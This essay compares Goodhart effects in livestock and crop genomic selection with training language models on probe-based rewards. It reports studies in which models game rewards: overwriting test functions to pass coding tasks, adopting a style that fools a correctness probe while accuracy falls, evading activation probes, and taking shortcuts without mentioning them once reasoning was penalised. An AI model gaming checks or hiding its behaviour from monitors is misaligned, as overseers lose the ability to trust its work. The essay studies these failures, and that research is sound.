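Runcie argues that cross-validation often gives the wrong accuracy, and the wheat simulation and the field data support this. Runcie also argues that researchers, by pursuing a higher accuracy figure, have ended up with methods that raise it without raising gain. Only this second claim describes a Goodhart effect, and the evidence for it is thinner. Runcie based the 2025 talk on preliminary results from a literature survey and simulations.

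A 2026 study by Caballero, Garcia-Abadillo and Jarquin, summarized by Science Societies, a website for agronomists and crop scientists, gives an example of how this could happen. Correcting field data for differences within the field made models worse at predicting the plants' observed traits but better at predicting the true genetic signal. A researcher who chose the model that best predicted the observed traits would therefore have chosen the one that was worse at predicting the genetic signal.

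Researchers also pick the highest of several estimates. *Assessment of genomic prediction and genetic gain in multi‑population half-sib families*, a 2026 study of a perennial grass, calculated expected gain from the highest predictive ability observed for each trait. The highest estimate is probably high partly because of luck. This is regressional Goodhart, with models instead of animals as the candidates, although using predictive ability in place of accuracy lowers the calculated gain.

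Howard and Lipka (2025), in *Genomic selection and reproducibility*, want researchers to aim for reproducible results instead of more complex models. But there is also evidence that the usual measure, predictive ability, works reasonably well. Wang and Yan (2026), in *Selection-aware metrics provide complementary decision-level information in plant genomic prediction*, compared models on maize and switchgrass. In 25% to 55% of comparisons, the model with the highest predictive ability was not the best at picking out top plants, but models with nearly equal predictive ability seldom differed much in how well they picked. They did pick somewhat different plants, with two common models sharing 73% of their top 5% in maize and 69% in switchgrass. However, Wang and Yan judged the candidates by observed traits, so their study can't show whether predictive ability is a good guide to genetic gain.

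A breeding program can also make fast progress when its predictions score poorly. In *Optimising realised genetic gain with low forward predictive ability across cycles*, Saradadevi, Amongi and colleagues (2026) describe a bean-breeding program in East Africa that cut cooking time by an average of 8 minutes a year, even though predictions for this trait were poor from one cycle to the next. The program succeeded because it ran short two-year cycles and collected new records in each, and the researchers conclude that it must keep doing so.

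All of this can happen without bad faith. Researchers who choose models by a flawed score are selecting them as breeders select animals, and the models do nothing to cause this. Farmers, however, can influence the score itself, because they control some of the records used to compute it.

### Cows that get better care

Preferential treatment means giving some cows better feed, housing or other care than their herd mates. Genetic evaluations correct for conditions shared by the whole herd, but not for special care given to some of its cows. If such care adds 1,000 kg to a cow's yield and heritability is 0.3, an evaluation based on that one record raises her estimated genetic value by 300 kg. Shrinkage reduces this error, but it can't remove it on average, as it can for errors due to luck, because the extra care goes mainly to cows that already look valuable.

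The error spreads when the cow joins the reference population. Her record then changes the estimated marker effects, which in turn alter the predictions for animals that never had special care.

Dassonneville, Baur and colleagues (2012), in *Inclusion of cow records in genomic evaluations and impact on bias*, measured the effect in three French dairy breeds. They compared 11,884 elite females that breeding companies had paid to genotype with 7,032 cows chosen to represent ordinary herds. They computed each cow's genomic prediction twice, once from bulls' data only and once with the cows' own records added. They did this for milk yield, which owners can raise with better care, and for somatic cell count, a measure of udder health that preferential treatment is very unlikely to bias. The table shows how much adding the cows' records raised the predictions on average, in genetic standard deviations.

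| Breed | Milk yield, elite | Milk yield, ordinary | Cell count, elite | Cell count, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 0.286 | 0.135 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Normande | 0.409 | 0.117 | 0.110 | 0.060 |
| Holstein | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.013 | 0.024 |

For milk yield, the rise was two to four times as large in elite cows as in ordinary ones. The difference was about 170 kg of milk in the Normande breed, 100 kg in the Montbéliarde and 80 kg in the Holstein. The elite cows were also genetically better for cell count, but adding their records changed the cell count predictions little, so genetic superiority alone doesn't explain the result.

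Nobody recorded how the owners had treated the cows. Dassonneville and colleagues call preferential treatment the most immediate explanation, but they could not rule out that the evaluation without cow records underrated the elite cows by leaving out their dams' records. They also could not explain why predictions for ordinary cows rose at all. The figures are also averages, and predictions for many elite cows fell.

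An American study found that adding uncorrected cow records made genomic predictions for Holstein bulls less reliable and more inflated. Markers on the X chromosome also had unusual effects, probably because they help tell cows from bulls and the model used them to account for the cows' inflated records. *The Causal Meaning of Genomic Predictors* (2015) warns that predictive ability in cross-validation does not directly show whether a predictor reflects causal effects. Cross-validation against inflated records would favor a model that had learned to predict the inflation.

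### Safeguards

A high genomic prediction can lead to special treatment. According to Canadian Dairy Network's *Steps to Reduce Bias in Genetic and Genomic Evaluations* (2014), semen from a top-ranked young bull is scarce and expensive at first, so owners use it on their best cows and take very good care of the calves. The bull's first daughters then produce more milk than their genes alone would explain. This inflates his evaluation and, through it, the genomic predictions of his sons and daughters.

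To detect such treatment, the network chose to look at the share of a bull's daughters that came from embryo transfer, a costly way to get more calves from a valuable cow. It found no effect on bulls' evaluations when the share was below 30%. It now subtracts 5.5 kg of milk from a bull's evaluation for each percentage point above 30%, so a bull at 60% loses 165 kg.

The network compares each cow's evaluation with the value predicted from the bulls in her pedigree. It expects the differences to follow a bell curve and moves outliers closer to their predicted values. Several top Holsteins lost between 200 and 450 points on the national index, from starting values above 2,000. But an exceptional cow may have inherited an unusually good set of genes. Dassonneville and colleagues, discussing a similar American correction, say that no one can really tell such a cow from one that received better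 care.

The Canadian Dairy Network's *Dairy Herd Recording Service Standards* (2010) set rules for supervised milk recording, and records must meet them to count in genetic evaluations. The Canadian Dairy Network also describes checks on unusually productive cows and herds, and comparisons of the milk recorded on test days with the milk shipped from the farm's tank. These checks can expose false records but not generous feeding, because a well-fed cow actually produces the milk recorded for her.

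Evaluators can also leave out cows' own records, as Canada and a group of European breeding organizations did at first. This avoids the bias in those records but discards useful information, including records from ordinary cows whose owners have little reason to favor them. Dassonneville and colleagues expected such cows to make up the future reference population.

Preferential treatment is adversarial Goodhart in the strict sense, because the owner is a separate agent who wants a valuable cow, while the evaluator wants to know her breeding value. The owner needn't intend to deceive anyone, since it makes sense to take good care of an expensive animal. Preferential treatment is also a causal failure, because extra feed raises the cow's record without changing her genes. Selection makes the error worse, because a breeder who picks the cows with the highest evaluations will tend to pick those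 whose owners have favored them most.

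## A language model rewarded by probes that read a frozen copy

An owner who inflates a cow's milk record can't change the cow's marker readings. Training on internal signals usually lacks this safeguard, because training can change the activations that the probe reads. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) added a safeguard in *Features as Rewards* by rewarding a language model with scores from probes that read the activations of a frozen copy, a version of the original model that training never altered.

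The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for understanding and changing the internals of neural networks. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Checking every statement during training would have been slow and expensive. So they collected labels once, fitted a predictor that takes little compute to those labels, and used it to choose among new candidates, as a breeder does with a reference population.

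### Five million labeled claims

The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an openly available Google model with 12 billion weights. Prasad and colleagues gave it about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history, and collected four long answers to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out every checkable claim and looked it up with web search. It did this twice, and a claim kept its label only if both checks agreed. Of nearly five million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported and 12% were unclear. The researchers counted the unsupported claims as hallucinations.

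They then asked Gemma to deal with its own false claims. They told it that a student had written the answer and that a grader had flagged one claim in it. Gemma could maintain the claim, correct it, or retract it without offering a replacement. It maintained 39% of the false claims, tried to correct 48%, and retracted 13%. Gemini graded the results. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, but 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

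These labels correspond to trait records, and Gemma's activations correspond to marker readings. The researchers fitted four probes. One finds where each claim begins and ends, another estimates the probability that the claim is false, and the other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction has succeeded. On held-out data, the probe for false claims scored a false claim higher than a true one 94% of the time. Its probabilities were also well calibrated, like a breeder's predictions with a slope of 1.

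### Training on the probes' scores

Each round of training began with new answers from the model being trained. The frozen copy processed these answers, and the probes flagged claims that seemed at least 70% likely to be false. The model then wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and training made the higher-scoring responses more likely. There were 360 updates, each based on 32,768 responses.

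The score came mainly from the probe for corrections or the probe for retractions. Prasad and colleagues also had the original Gemma judge each response. Unreadable responses lost points, and vague ones earned nothing.

Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so the researchers scaled down the reward for retractions and added an adjustable penalty that steered the model toward 60% corrections and 40% retractions. The model still favored retractions at first. After 60 updates, it properly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught, but it corrected fewer than 3% of them. By the end, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

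### What the 58% consists of

The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test questions, is for the trained model used together with its probes. During the test, the probes flagged doubtful claims as the model wrote. For each flagged claim, the model produced 32 responses, and the system selected the most common type of action among them. It then added the highest-scoring response of that type to the answer, and the model continued from there.

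The table follows the false claims in an average answer, calculated from the researchers' detailed results for three runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model with corrections and retractions placed in its text | 9.6 | 35 |
| The same, counting claims that these resolved or spoiled | 7.4 | 13 |

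Without the probes, the trained model therefore made 10% fewer false claims. Even this reduction was a side effect, because the training rewarded only the responses to flagged claims, not the original answers. The number of checkable claims per answer stayed at about 63, so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims.

The 35 points come from what the model writes after a correction. Goodfire's blog post *Features as Rewards* explains that a correction stops later claims from building on the error and may also make the model more careful. Much of this effect needs no training. The original Gemma made about a quarter fewer false claims when its own corrections and retractions were added to its text. When the errors these resolved are also counted, the original model with probes reduced false claims by about 31%, more than half of the headline figure.

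Training most changed how the model handled flagged claims. With a single attempt, the share of flagged false claims that it fixed or properly retracted rose from 17% to 52%. Choosing the best of 32 attempts added little to the overall result, which would have been about 57% without it.

The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the examples they had used to fit the reward probes. The fine-tuned model made 39% fewer hallucinations with the detection probes attached, but without them it made as many as before. This suggests the reward taught the model something the labeled examples alone did not, although the comparison rests on one run.

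General ability changed little. On ten standard tests, the largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge.

### Ninety times cheaper, before the labels

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to grade every response in the first 300 updates would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees. The probes graded those responses for about $3,818 in computing time, roughly 90 times less.

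The comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. At the same price, and assuming one search fee per request, labeling would have cost roughly $60,000, which would cut the saving on a single run to about fivefold. But later runs could reuse the labels, and a project that relied on Gemini for rewards would still need some of them to find the doubtful claims. The economics are similar in dairy breeding, where records are expensive and each further prediction costs little.

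### Why the reader is frozen

Let y be a piece of text and θ the weights of the model in training. Call that model's activations h_θ(y), and call the original model's activations on the same text h₀(y). If p is the probe, then attaching it to the model in training gives the reward

R = p(h_θ(y))

Training can raise R by changing the text, or by changing the activations that the same text produces. With the frozen copy, the reward is

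R = p(h₀(y))

and only the text can change.

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, described a second safeguard in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Goodfire's model received only a single number for each response. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight to improve the result. If backpropagation ran through a probe attached to the model in training, it would calculate exactly how to change the model's activations to evade the probe, and McGrath considers such evasion almost trivial. Other researchers have trained models without a frozen copy, with mixed results.

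The frozen copy and its probes correspond to marker effects estimated once in a fixed reference population. Training changes the text but not the formula that scores it, just as selection changed the plants but not their scoring formula when Müller and colleagues bred maize for 30 cycles on one set of marker effects. The training method also somewhat resembles breeding, since the model produces 32 variants and the best ones have more influence on what it writes next.

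The analogy is weaker for what is passed on, because text has nothing like the genetic linkage between a marker and a favorable variant. A model can learn the tone of a good correction without learning the fact that should go with it, which would be more like editing a marker without changing the variant.

Choosing the best of several responses is a purer case of selection, because it leaves the model unchanged. When the researchers tested this with the untrained Gemma, a single attempt resolved 17% of the false claims the probes had caught. When the probes chose the best of 256 attempts, that rose to 34%, and the rate was still rising slowly. When Gemma instead rated its own attempts in writing, the rate was 22%, so its activations contained information that its written ratings did not. The probes' choices showed no sign of getting worse under stronger selection, but this was one round,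 whereas a breeder's choices build on each other for generations.

### Whether the probes still worked

The researchers tested whether the probes could still read the trained model's own activations. The detection probes caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterward. When they flagged a claim, they were right 88% of the time. With corrections placed in the text, they caught 56% of false claims and were right 85% of the time.

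In a stricter check, the researchers used the probes that had supplied the reward to pick the best of 32 responses, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with those from the trained model. The chosen responses resolved about 55% of the caught false claims in both cases.

Goodfire interprets this as evidence that the model's behavior was easier to change than its representations. That may be true, but the experiment was a weak test of it. The reward depended only on the frozen copy's activations, so changing the trained model's own activations would not in itself have raised the reward. The result shows that 360 updates did not disturb those activations as a side effect, but it can't show how well the probes would have worked if changing the activations had raised the reward.

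### Text that misleads a fixed reader

Probes that read a frozen copy of the model can still score a text wrongly. In one test answer, the model cited a nonexistent 2018 World Trade Organization ruling on Canadian dairy products. Its correction withdrew the citation but added that such disputes had mainly been settled without formal panels, which is also false. This correction had the highest score of any in its batch of 32. Overall, 42% of the false claims that the probes caught were still handled badly.

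Regressional Goodhart is enough to explain such cases. More worryingly, training might gradually teach the model to write text that exploits the probes' errors. The share of caught false claims that the model fixed, as graded by Gemini, was still rising when training ended, which is some evidence against this. But in single attempts, the share that it either fixed or properly retracted fell from 56% to 52% over the last 60 updates, as proper retractions became less common. Prasad and colleagues accept that the model could learn to evade the probes with further optimization.

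Gemini's grades are not fully independent evidence, though, because Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes. If it tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, the probes will have learned to accept it too, and the final evaluation will miss it. Dairy evaluators face the same difficulty with cows that received special care. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against such shared errors, but did not give an error rate. McGrath argues that the model is very unlikely to have learned to mislead a grader that searches the web. This argument is reasonable for tricks that look deliberate, but weaker for errors that the probes picked up from Gemini's labels.

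The detection probes sometimes flag a true claim, which the model should then maintain. Gemma did so about 37% of the time before training and almost never afterward. None of the reward rules that the researchers list gives credit for keeping a claim, and they fitted the reward probes only on responses to false claims, so the model learned to back down whenever it was challenged. This spoiled about one true claim per answer and took roughly 5 points off the overall reduction. The 58% figure already includes this loss.

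The closest match is extremal Goodhart, in the version where a simplification stops working under optimization pressure. Most flagged claims were false, so treating them all as false was a fair approximation, but training pushed the model to act on that approximation every time.

### Text unlike the reference data

The probes learned from answers that the original Gemma wrote. As training changes the model, its new answers may differ from those answers, just as later generations differ from a breeder's reference population. The frozen copy would still process text in the same way, but the association between its activations and the truth might no longer hold for the new answers.

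Prasad and colleagues limited this drift with a penalty for departing from a reference version of the model. They replaced that version with the current model every 192 updates, so toward the end the penalty no longer measured the distance from the original. The model still changed little overall, and the test questions resembled the training questions, since they came from the same collection and covered four of the same subjects. The experiment gives little evidence of how the probes would do on new kinds of questions, much as cross-validation within families gives little evidence of accuracy in the next generation.

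In about 3% of answers, the inserted corrections derailed the model. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, it first corrected a detail, later denied knowing the case at all, and then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said. The researchers attribute this to the corrections putting the model in an unfamiliar situation, since training had never placed corrections in the middle of an answer.

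In The Cognitive Revolution interview, McGrath said that harder training made the model somewhat incoherent before the probes were misled. The team stopped training at that point. If further training on a reward makes the model less coherent, the reward no longer tracks what the researchers wanted, even if the probe still ranks corrections properly.

A developer could respond to drift as breeders do, by retraining the predictor. Gemini would label some of the trained model's responses, and the developer would refit the probes to those labeled responses. Prasad and colleagues did not try this, but they suggest a related remedy, which is to use a more expensive checker whenever the probe's prediction is uncertain.

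They also did not run the most informative arm of the sorting test, which would have used Gemini's own grades as the reward. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the remaining error comes from using the probes as a substitute for those grades. The omission is understandable, because that arm would have cost at least $344,064.

### Goodfire's later use of the method

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. Its home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, advertises the 58% reduction and the 90-fold saving. Its contracts with large customers start in the seven figures. It now also sells Silico, a platform on which AI agents run interpretability and training experiments, for $1,000 a month. The product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, offers to help customers shape their models' behavior but does not report a repeat of the hallucination experiment. No independent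 team appears to have published a replication either.

Goodfire has been more cautious about the method than its advertising might suggest. McGrath and Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, both advised against using it on the most advanced models for now, and Balsam would not use it to make a model less deceptive. They prefer to use it on problems like hallucination, where the stakes are low and researchers can check the results. Balsam pointed out that Goodfire sells monitors that read activations, so a training method that ruined such monitors would hurt its business.

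In *Thinking in Silico*, an August 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam said Goodfire had made related methods work on models with up to a trillion weights, though he did not name this experiment. He also said that models had evaded the probe in some of the company's own tests but not in others, depending on the setup.

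## Experiments in which the internal signal itself became the training target

Published experiments on training against probes have produced results about as mixed as those of the in-house tests Balsam described. Interpreting them requires a control, because a probe can lose accuracy even when training doesn't use it. In breeding, the control is a herd bred without selection. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further for some other purpose.

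### Probes that nobody trained against

Most of these studies measure a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe scores a random example with the property, such as a toxic reply, above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An old probe often works less well on a fine-tuned model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that refitting the original model's probes on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance. The activations usually still encoded the distinction the probe was trained to detect, but in a somewhat different pattern. Tuning for privacy did the most damage to probes for private information, which resembles the maize bred on true values, where selecting on the goal made the predictor less accurate. But safety tuning left a probe for refusals comparatively stable.

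*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuning with quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Fine-tuning the models to refuse harmful requests made old probes clearly worse, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts, can also make a probe outdated. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe frozen before training on a coding reward fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Probes refitted during training fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest may have occurred because the activations no longer carried some information in a form a simple probe could use, but the experiment can't confirm this.

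Other probes still worked after the model was trained further. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took truth probes from the base version of Mistral-7B, an open model, and applied them to the version trained to follow instructions. On four sets of statements, these probes scored between 0.2 percentage points lower and 4.7 points higher than probes fitted on the newer version. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes from base models also worked on distilled models, which developers train on another model's outputs.

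The worst figure comes from work by Taufeeque and colleagues that *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites. After reinforcement learning that never used the probe, the probe's mean AUC on unfamiliar material was 0.376 across four models, which is worse than guessing. The models differed widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes one way a truth probe could go wrong like this. If researchers fit it only on tasks that call for honest answers, the probe may have learned to detect either the true answer or the answer the task prescribes, because the two differ only when a task calls for a lie.

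The controls ranged from no loss of accuracy to complete failure, so a drop in accuracy after training on a probe's score is weak evidence that the score caused it unless the experiment is compared with its own control.

### Toxicity probes in two kinds of training

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, ran such comparisons on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training. They asked it to respond to toxic online comments, labeled its replies with a separate toxicity classifier, and fitted each probe on 500 replies.

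In the first method, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict 10,000 toxic comments while a probe penalized it for toxic-looking activations. The quantity to minimize was

L = L_LM + λ p(h)

where L_LM is the error in predicting the text, h is the average activation at one layer, p(h) is the toxicity probability that the probe assigns to it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Backpropagation ran through the probe, which is the arrangement that McGrath considered almost trivial to evade.

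The second method was preference optimization. The original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. Training then made the least toxic reply more likely relative to the most toxic one. In a comparison run, the toxicity classifier picked the replies instead.

The table shows the share of toxic replies after training and the AUC of three sets of probes. Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. The held-out probes were made before training but not used in it.

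| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preferences, classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

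The old probes still detected toxicity after the model had trained against them, and so did refitted ones. But in the fine-tuning runs, the penalty had little effect. Wehner and Fritz ran each setting once, on 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. In a side experiment with ten probes, they made the penalty up to 1,000 times stronger, but toxicity stayed between 32% and 42%, with no consistent improvement.

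The AUC may also overstate how useful the old probes were. Wehner and Fritz suspect that the penalty lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless replies without changing their order. A toxic reply that used to score 0.8 and now scores 0.4 would no longer trigger an alarm set at 0.5, even if it still outranked every harmless reply. A developer would need newly labeled replies to lower the threshold.

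By the sorting test, the run without a penalty is the control for fine-tuning. In that run, the held-out probes did as well as refitted ones, so ordinary fine-tuning did not visibly reduce their performance. In the run with the penalty, the single probe that supplied it did 0.03 worse than in the control. If this difference is real, it is specific to training on the score, and the model adapted slightly against the predictor.

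The preference runs gave the opposite result. The classifier supplied both the labels and the final measure of toxicity, so training on its choices corresponds to breeding on true values. Held-out probes lost more accuracy when the classifier made the choices than when a probe did. The held-out probes' errors can't have caused that loss, because nobody trained on their scores, so extremal Goodhart is the closest type. But a refitted probe should normally do at least as well as an old one, and here it did worse (0.770 against 0.866). Only 11% of replies were still toxic, so the refitted probes may have had too few toxic examples to learn from.

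Wehner and Fritz propose that preference optimization gives a model an incentive to keep the features a probe reads. A simpler explanation is that it gives the model no incentive to change them. The probe scored the replies once, before training, using the original model's activations, so later changes in activations could not affect which replies counted as better. The method resembles Goodfire's frozen copy in this respect, and it doesn't test what a model does when changing its activations would raise its score.

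*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives stronger evidence for refitting. A fixed probe stopped working as a training target, but probes updated or refitted during training still detected the harmful signal. Refitting a probe during training is much like re-estimating marker effects every generation in a breeding program.

### A correctness probe as the only reward

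A clearer failure comes from a student project for a Stanford course. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, to solve arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle, for example, was to make 62 using 97, 11 and 46 once each, which can be solved with 97 − 46 + 11. A short program can check any answer exactly, so the students always knew the true accuracy.

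Training first used this checker as the reward. Over 100 updates, the share of puzzles solved rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. A probe that read the activations at the end of the model's reasoning then predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.982. A probe fitted before this training still reached 0.953, so ordinary reinforcement learning did it little harm. Using the newer probe to pick the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

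The students then replaced the checker with the probe. Over another 100 updates, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while true accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Accuracy hardly changed for about the first 30 updates, so a shorter experiment would have looked safe. A second run started with the model as it was before the checker's training. Its score also reached 0.99, but its accuracy began falling immediately and dropped from 30% to 17%.

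The probe had learned to associate correct answers with an orderly style of reasoning. In the reference data, a count of stylistic features did correlate with correctness, at 0.32. By the end of the second run, every response had the style, and the correlation was 0.03. In effect, the model had changed the marker, which was the style, without changing the causal locus.

This experiment had one of Goodfire's two safeguards and part of the other. Training received only a score for each response. A separate copy of the model supplied the activations, but the students replaced it with the latest version each round. A permanently frozen copy might not have prevented the failure anyway, because the misleading style was in the text.

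The second run is a fairly clean test of which kind of failure occurred, because it had the same starting model, training method and number of updates as the run with the checker. Accuracy nearly doubled when the checker gave the reward and nearly halved when the probe did, so the failure is specific to the probe's score. The empty style shows that the model adapted against the predictor, which rules out bad luck in selection. The failure is also causal Goodhart, because training raised the proxy by changing something that does not make an answer correct. But the experiment covers one small model on one kind of puzzle, with a single run from each starting point.

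### Whether the probe's direction became causal

A probe's weights define a direction in the model's activation space. If the model uses that direction to solve puzzles, pushing its activations in that direction should improve its answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy tried this at three strengths, continuing about 97 partly finished responses at each strength, and compared the results with those from pushes in random directions.

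Before the probe became the reward, accuracy with its direction differed from accuracy with a random direction by −7, +2 and −3 percentage points. The students concluded that the probe's direction predicted correctness without causing it. Afterward, the differences were +4, +8 and −5 points. For a second direction, which also predicted correctness but had not been part of the reward, the differences stayed within 2 points of zero. The students concluded that training on the probe had made its direction partly causal.

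The evidence for this is weak. The eight-point difference amounts to about eight responses, and its sampling error is roughly six points if the two sets of responses are independent. The push along the probe's direction raised accuracy only from 23.7% to 25.3%, and most of the difference arose because the random push lowered accuracy to 17.0%.

Their other two designs kept the checker and gave the probe a smaller role. In the first, the reward was the checker's score multiplied by the probe's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. In the second, the probe selected four of eight responses for the model to learn from, and the checker graded them. Neither run collapsed, and accuracy on the first answer was 61.1% in the first and 59.8% in the second, compared with 58.3% with the checker alone. The students don't claim that these gains are significant. Both designs also require a reliable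 checker, which makes a probe much less necessary.

### A probe against cheating on code

*Steering RL Training* (2025), by Aria Wong, tested probes against reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing the task. Wong trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, on programming problems and left a flaw in the setup that let the model overwrite the function that tested its code, and so pass without solving the problem. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of cases. In every run without countermeasures, the model discovered the flaw within about 100 updates, and the trained models exploited it about 79% of the time.

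Wong fitted a probe to the original model's activations on examples of hacking and honest solutions, then used it in two ways. A penalty subtracted as many points from each flagged response as a correct solution earned. Screening removed flagged responses, so the model learned nothing from them. Neither method backpropagated through the probe. Wong repeated each setup three times and also tried other monitors, including one with access to the ground truth and a language model judge.

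None of the three runs with the probe penalty learned to hack, and none contained more than three hacked responses during training. The probe classified only 80% of responses correctly, yet it outperformed a monitor that used the true labels but deliberately made 10% of them wrong. One of the three runs with that monitor's penalty learned to hack. Wong suggests that the probe may respond to precursors of hacking, in which case some of its apparent errors were useful. But with three runs per monitor, chance could also explain the difference.

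The penalty also began when hacking was extremely rare, so the model had few successful hacks to learn from and few chances to find hacks that the probe missed. A probe that can prevent a behavior from starting may be less able to remove it once it is common.

Screening with the probe failed in one of three runs. In that run, the probe became less accurate early on and eventually discarded more than half of the responses. The few hacks it missed then had a large influence on what remained. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

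In the three failed runs that used screening by a probe or a judge, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, while it changed little in the runs that didn't learn to hack. A reader commenting on *Steering RL Training* asked whether the model had learned to get around the probe or the probe had just drifted out of date. Wong thinks there were too few runs to tell. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the probe's accuracy in runs screened by a different monitor. If it fell as much in those runs, drift or the spread of hacking would be enough to explain the drop.

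Even without drift, screening resembles a breeder's culling on an imperfect score. The model learns from the hacks that the probe missed. This is regressional Goodhart in the first round, and it can become adaptation against the predictor if the model then produces more hacks of the same kind.

On the Manifund funding page for *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, a user of the project's code reports that the work replicates. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which studies the same model on a similar task, finds that training can produce models that evade even highly accurate probes. It also finds that better monitors can cut reward hacking from 70–100% to zero in medical chat and biography writing. Monitors that gave the model more to learn from were better at suppressing hacking, but models evaded them more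 often.

### The penalty that reached written reasoning

Google reported a related accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

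The accident involved written reasoning rather than activations, so it doesn't show what would happen if Google trained a model on a probe. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, but some activations must still produce the shortcut, though a fixed probe may no longer detect them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that the accident occurred in a small run that was not part of any production model. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, even as the model wrote about hacking less. If hacks also grew by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and those the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

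In a comparable control run, the penalty could not affect the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed about level. Ordinary training therefore does not explain why the model stopped mentioning hacking in the other run. By the sorting test, this failure is specific to optimizing the signal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, it is a causal failure, because training changed the proxy (what the model wrote) without reducing the behavior the proxy was supposed to reveal.

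Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Google cites its own accident of this kind as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

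## Whether anything adapts against the predictor in a herd or in a trained model

One objection to comparing AI training with breeding is that nothing in a herd adapts to the predictor. A cow's DNA stays the same whatever score the breeder computes from it, while training changes the network that produces the score. On this view, breeding can show how a predictor goes out of date, but not what happens when something adapts to defeat it.

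Selection on a genomic prediction follows a gradient, as gradient-based training does. The objection is partly right, but in one common version it is wrong to contrast the two on the grounds that selection only chooses among existing candidates, while training calculates how to raise the score.

### Selection as a step up the gradient

A gradient measures how fast a quantity rises as each of its inputs increases. Gradient ascent changes each input slightly in the direction that raises the quantity. A short derivation shows that choosing parents by a score changes a herd's marker frequencies in this way.

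Let x_j be the number of copies of a variant that an animal carries at marker j, and β_j the estimated effect of each copy. The breeder keeps the candidates with the highest predictions, which average iσ above the rest of their generation, where i is the selection intensity and σ is the standard deviation of the predictions. A regression of x_j on the prediction has the slope cov(x_j, û)/σ², so the chosen parents carry i cov(x_j, û)/σ more copies than average. If the markers are independent and mating is random, the covariance is 2p_j(1 − p_j)β_j, with p_j the variant's frequency. Each animal has two copies of the position, so the frequency changes by half the difference in copies:

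Δp_j ≈ i β_j p_j(1 − p_j) / σ

The herd's average prediction is 2Σ p_jβ_j plus a constant, so it rises by 2β_j for each unit of p_j. Selection moves each frequency in the direction that raises this average. The change is proportional to the slope and to p_j(1 − p_j), which acts as a step size. Suppose β is 60 kg of milk, i is 1.75 and σ is 525 kg. In one generation, a variant's frequency rises by 0.05 if it starts at 0.5, and by about 0.01 if it starts at 0.05. A variant with a frequency of 1 cannot become more common.

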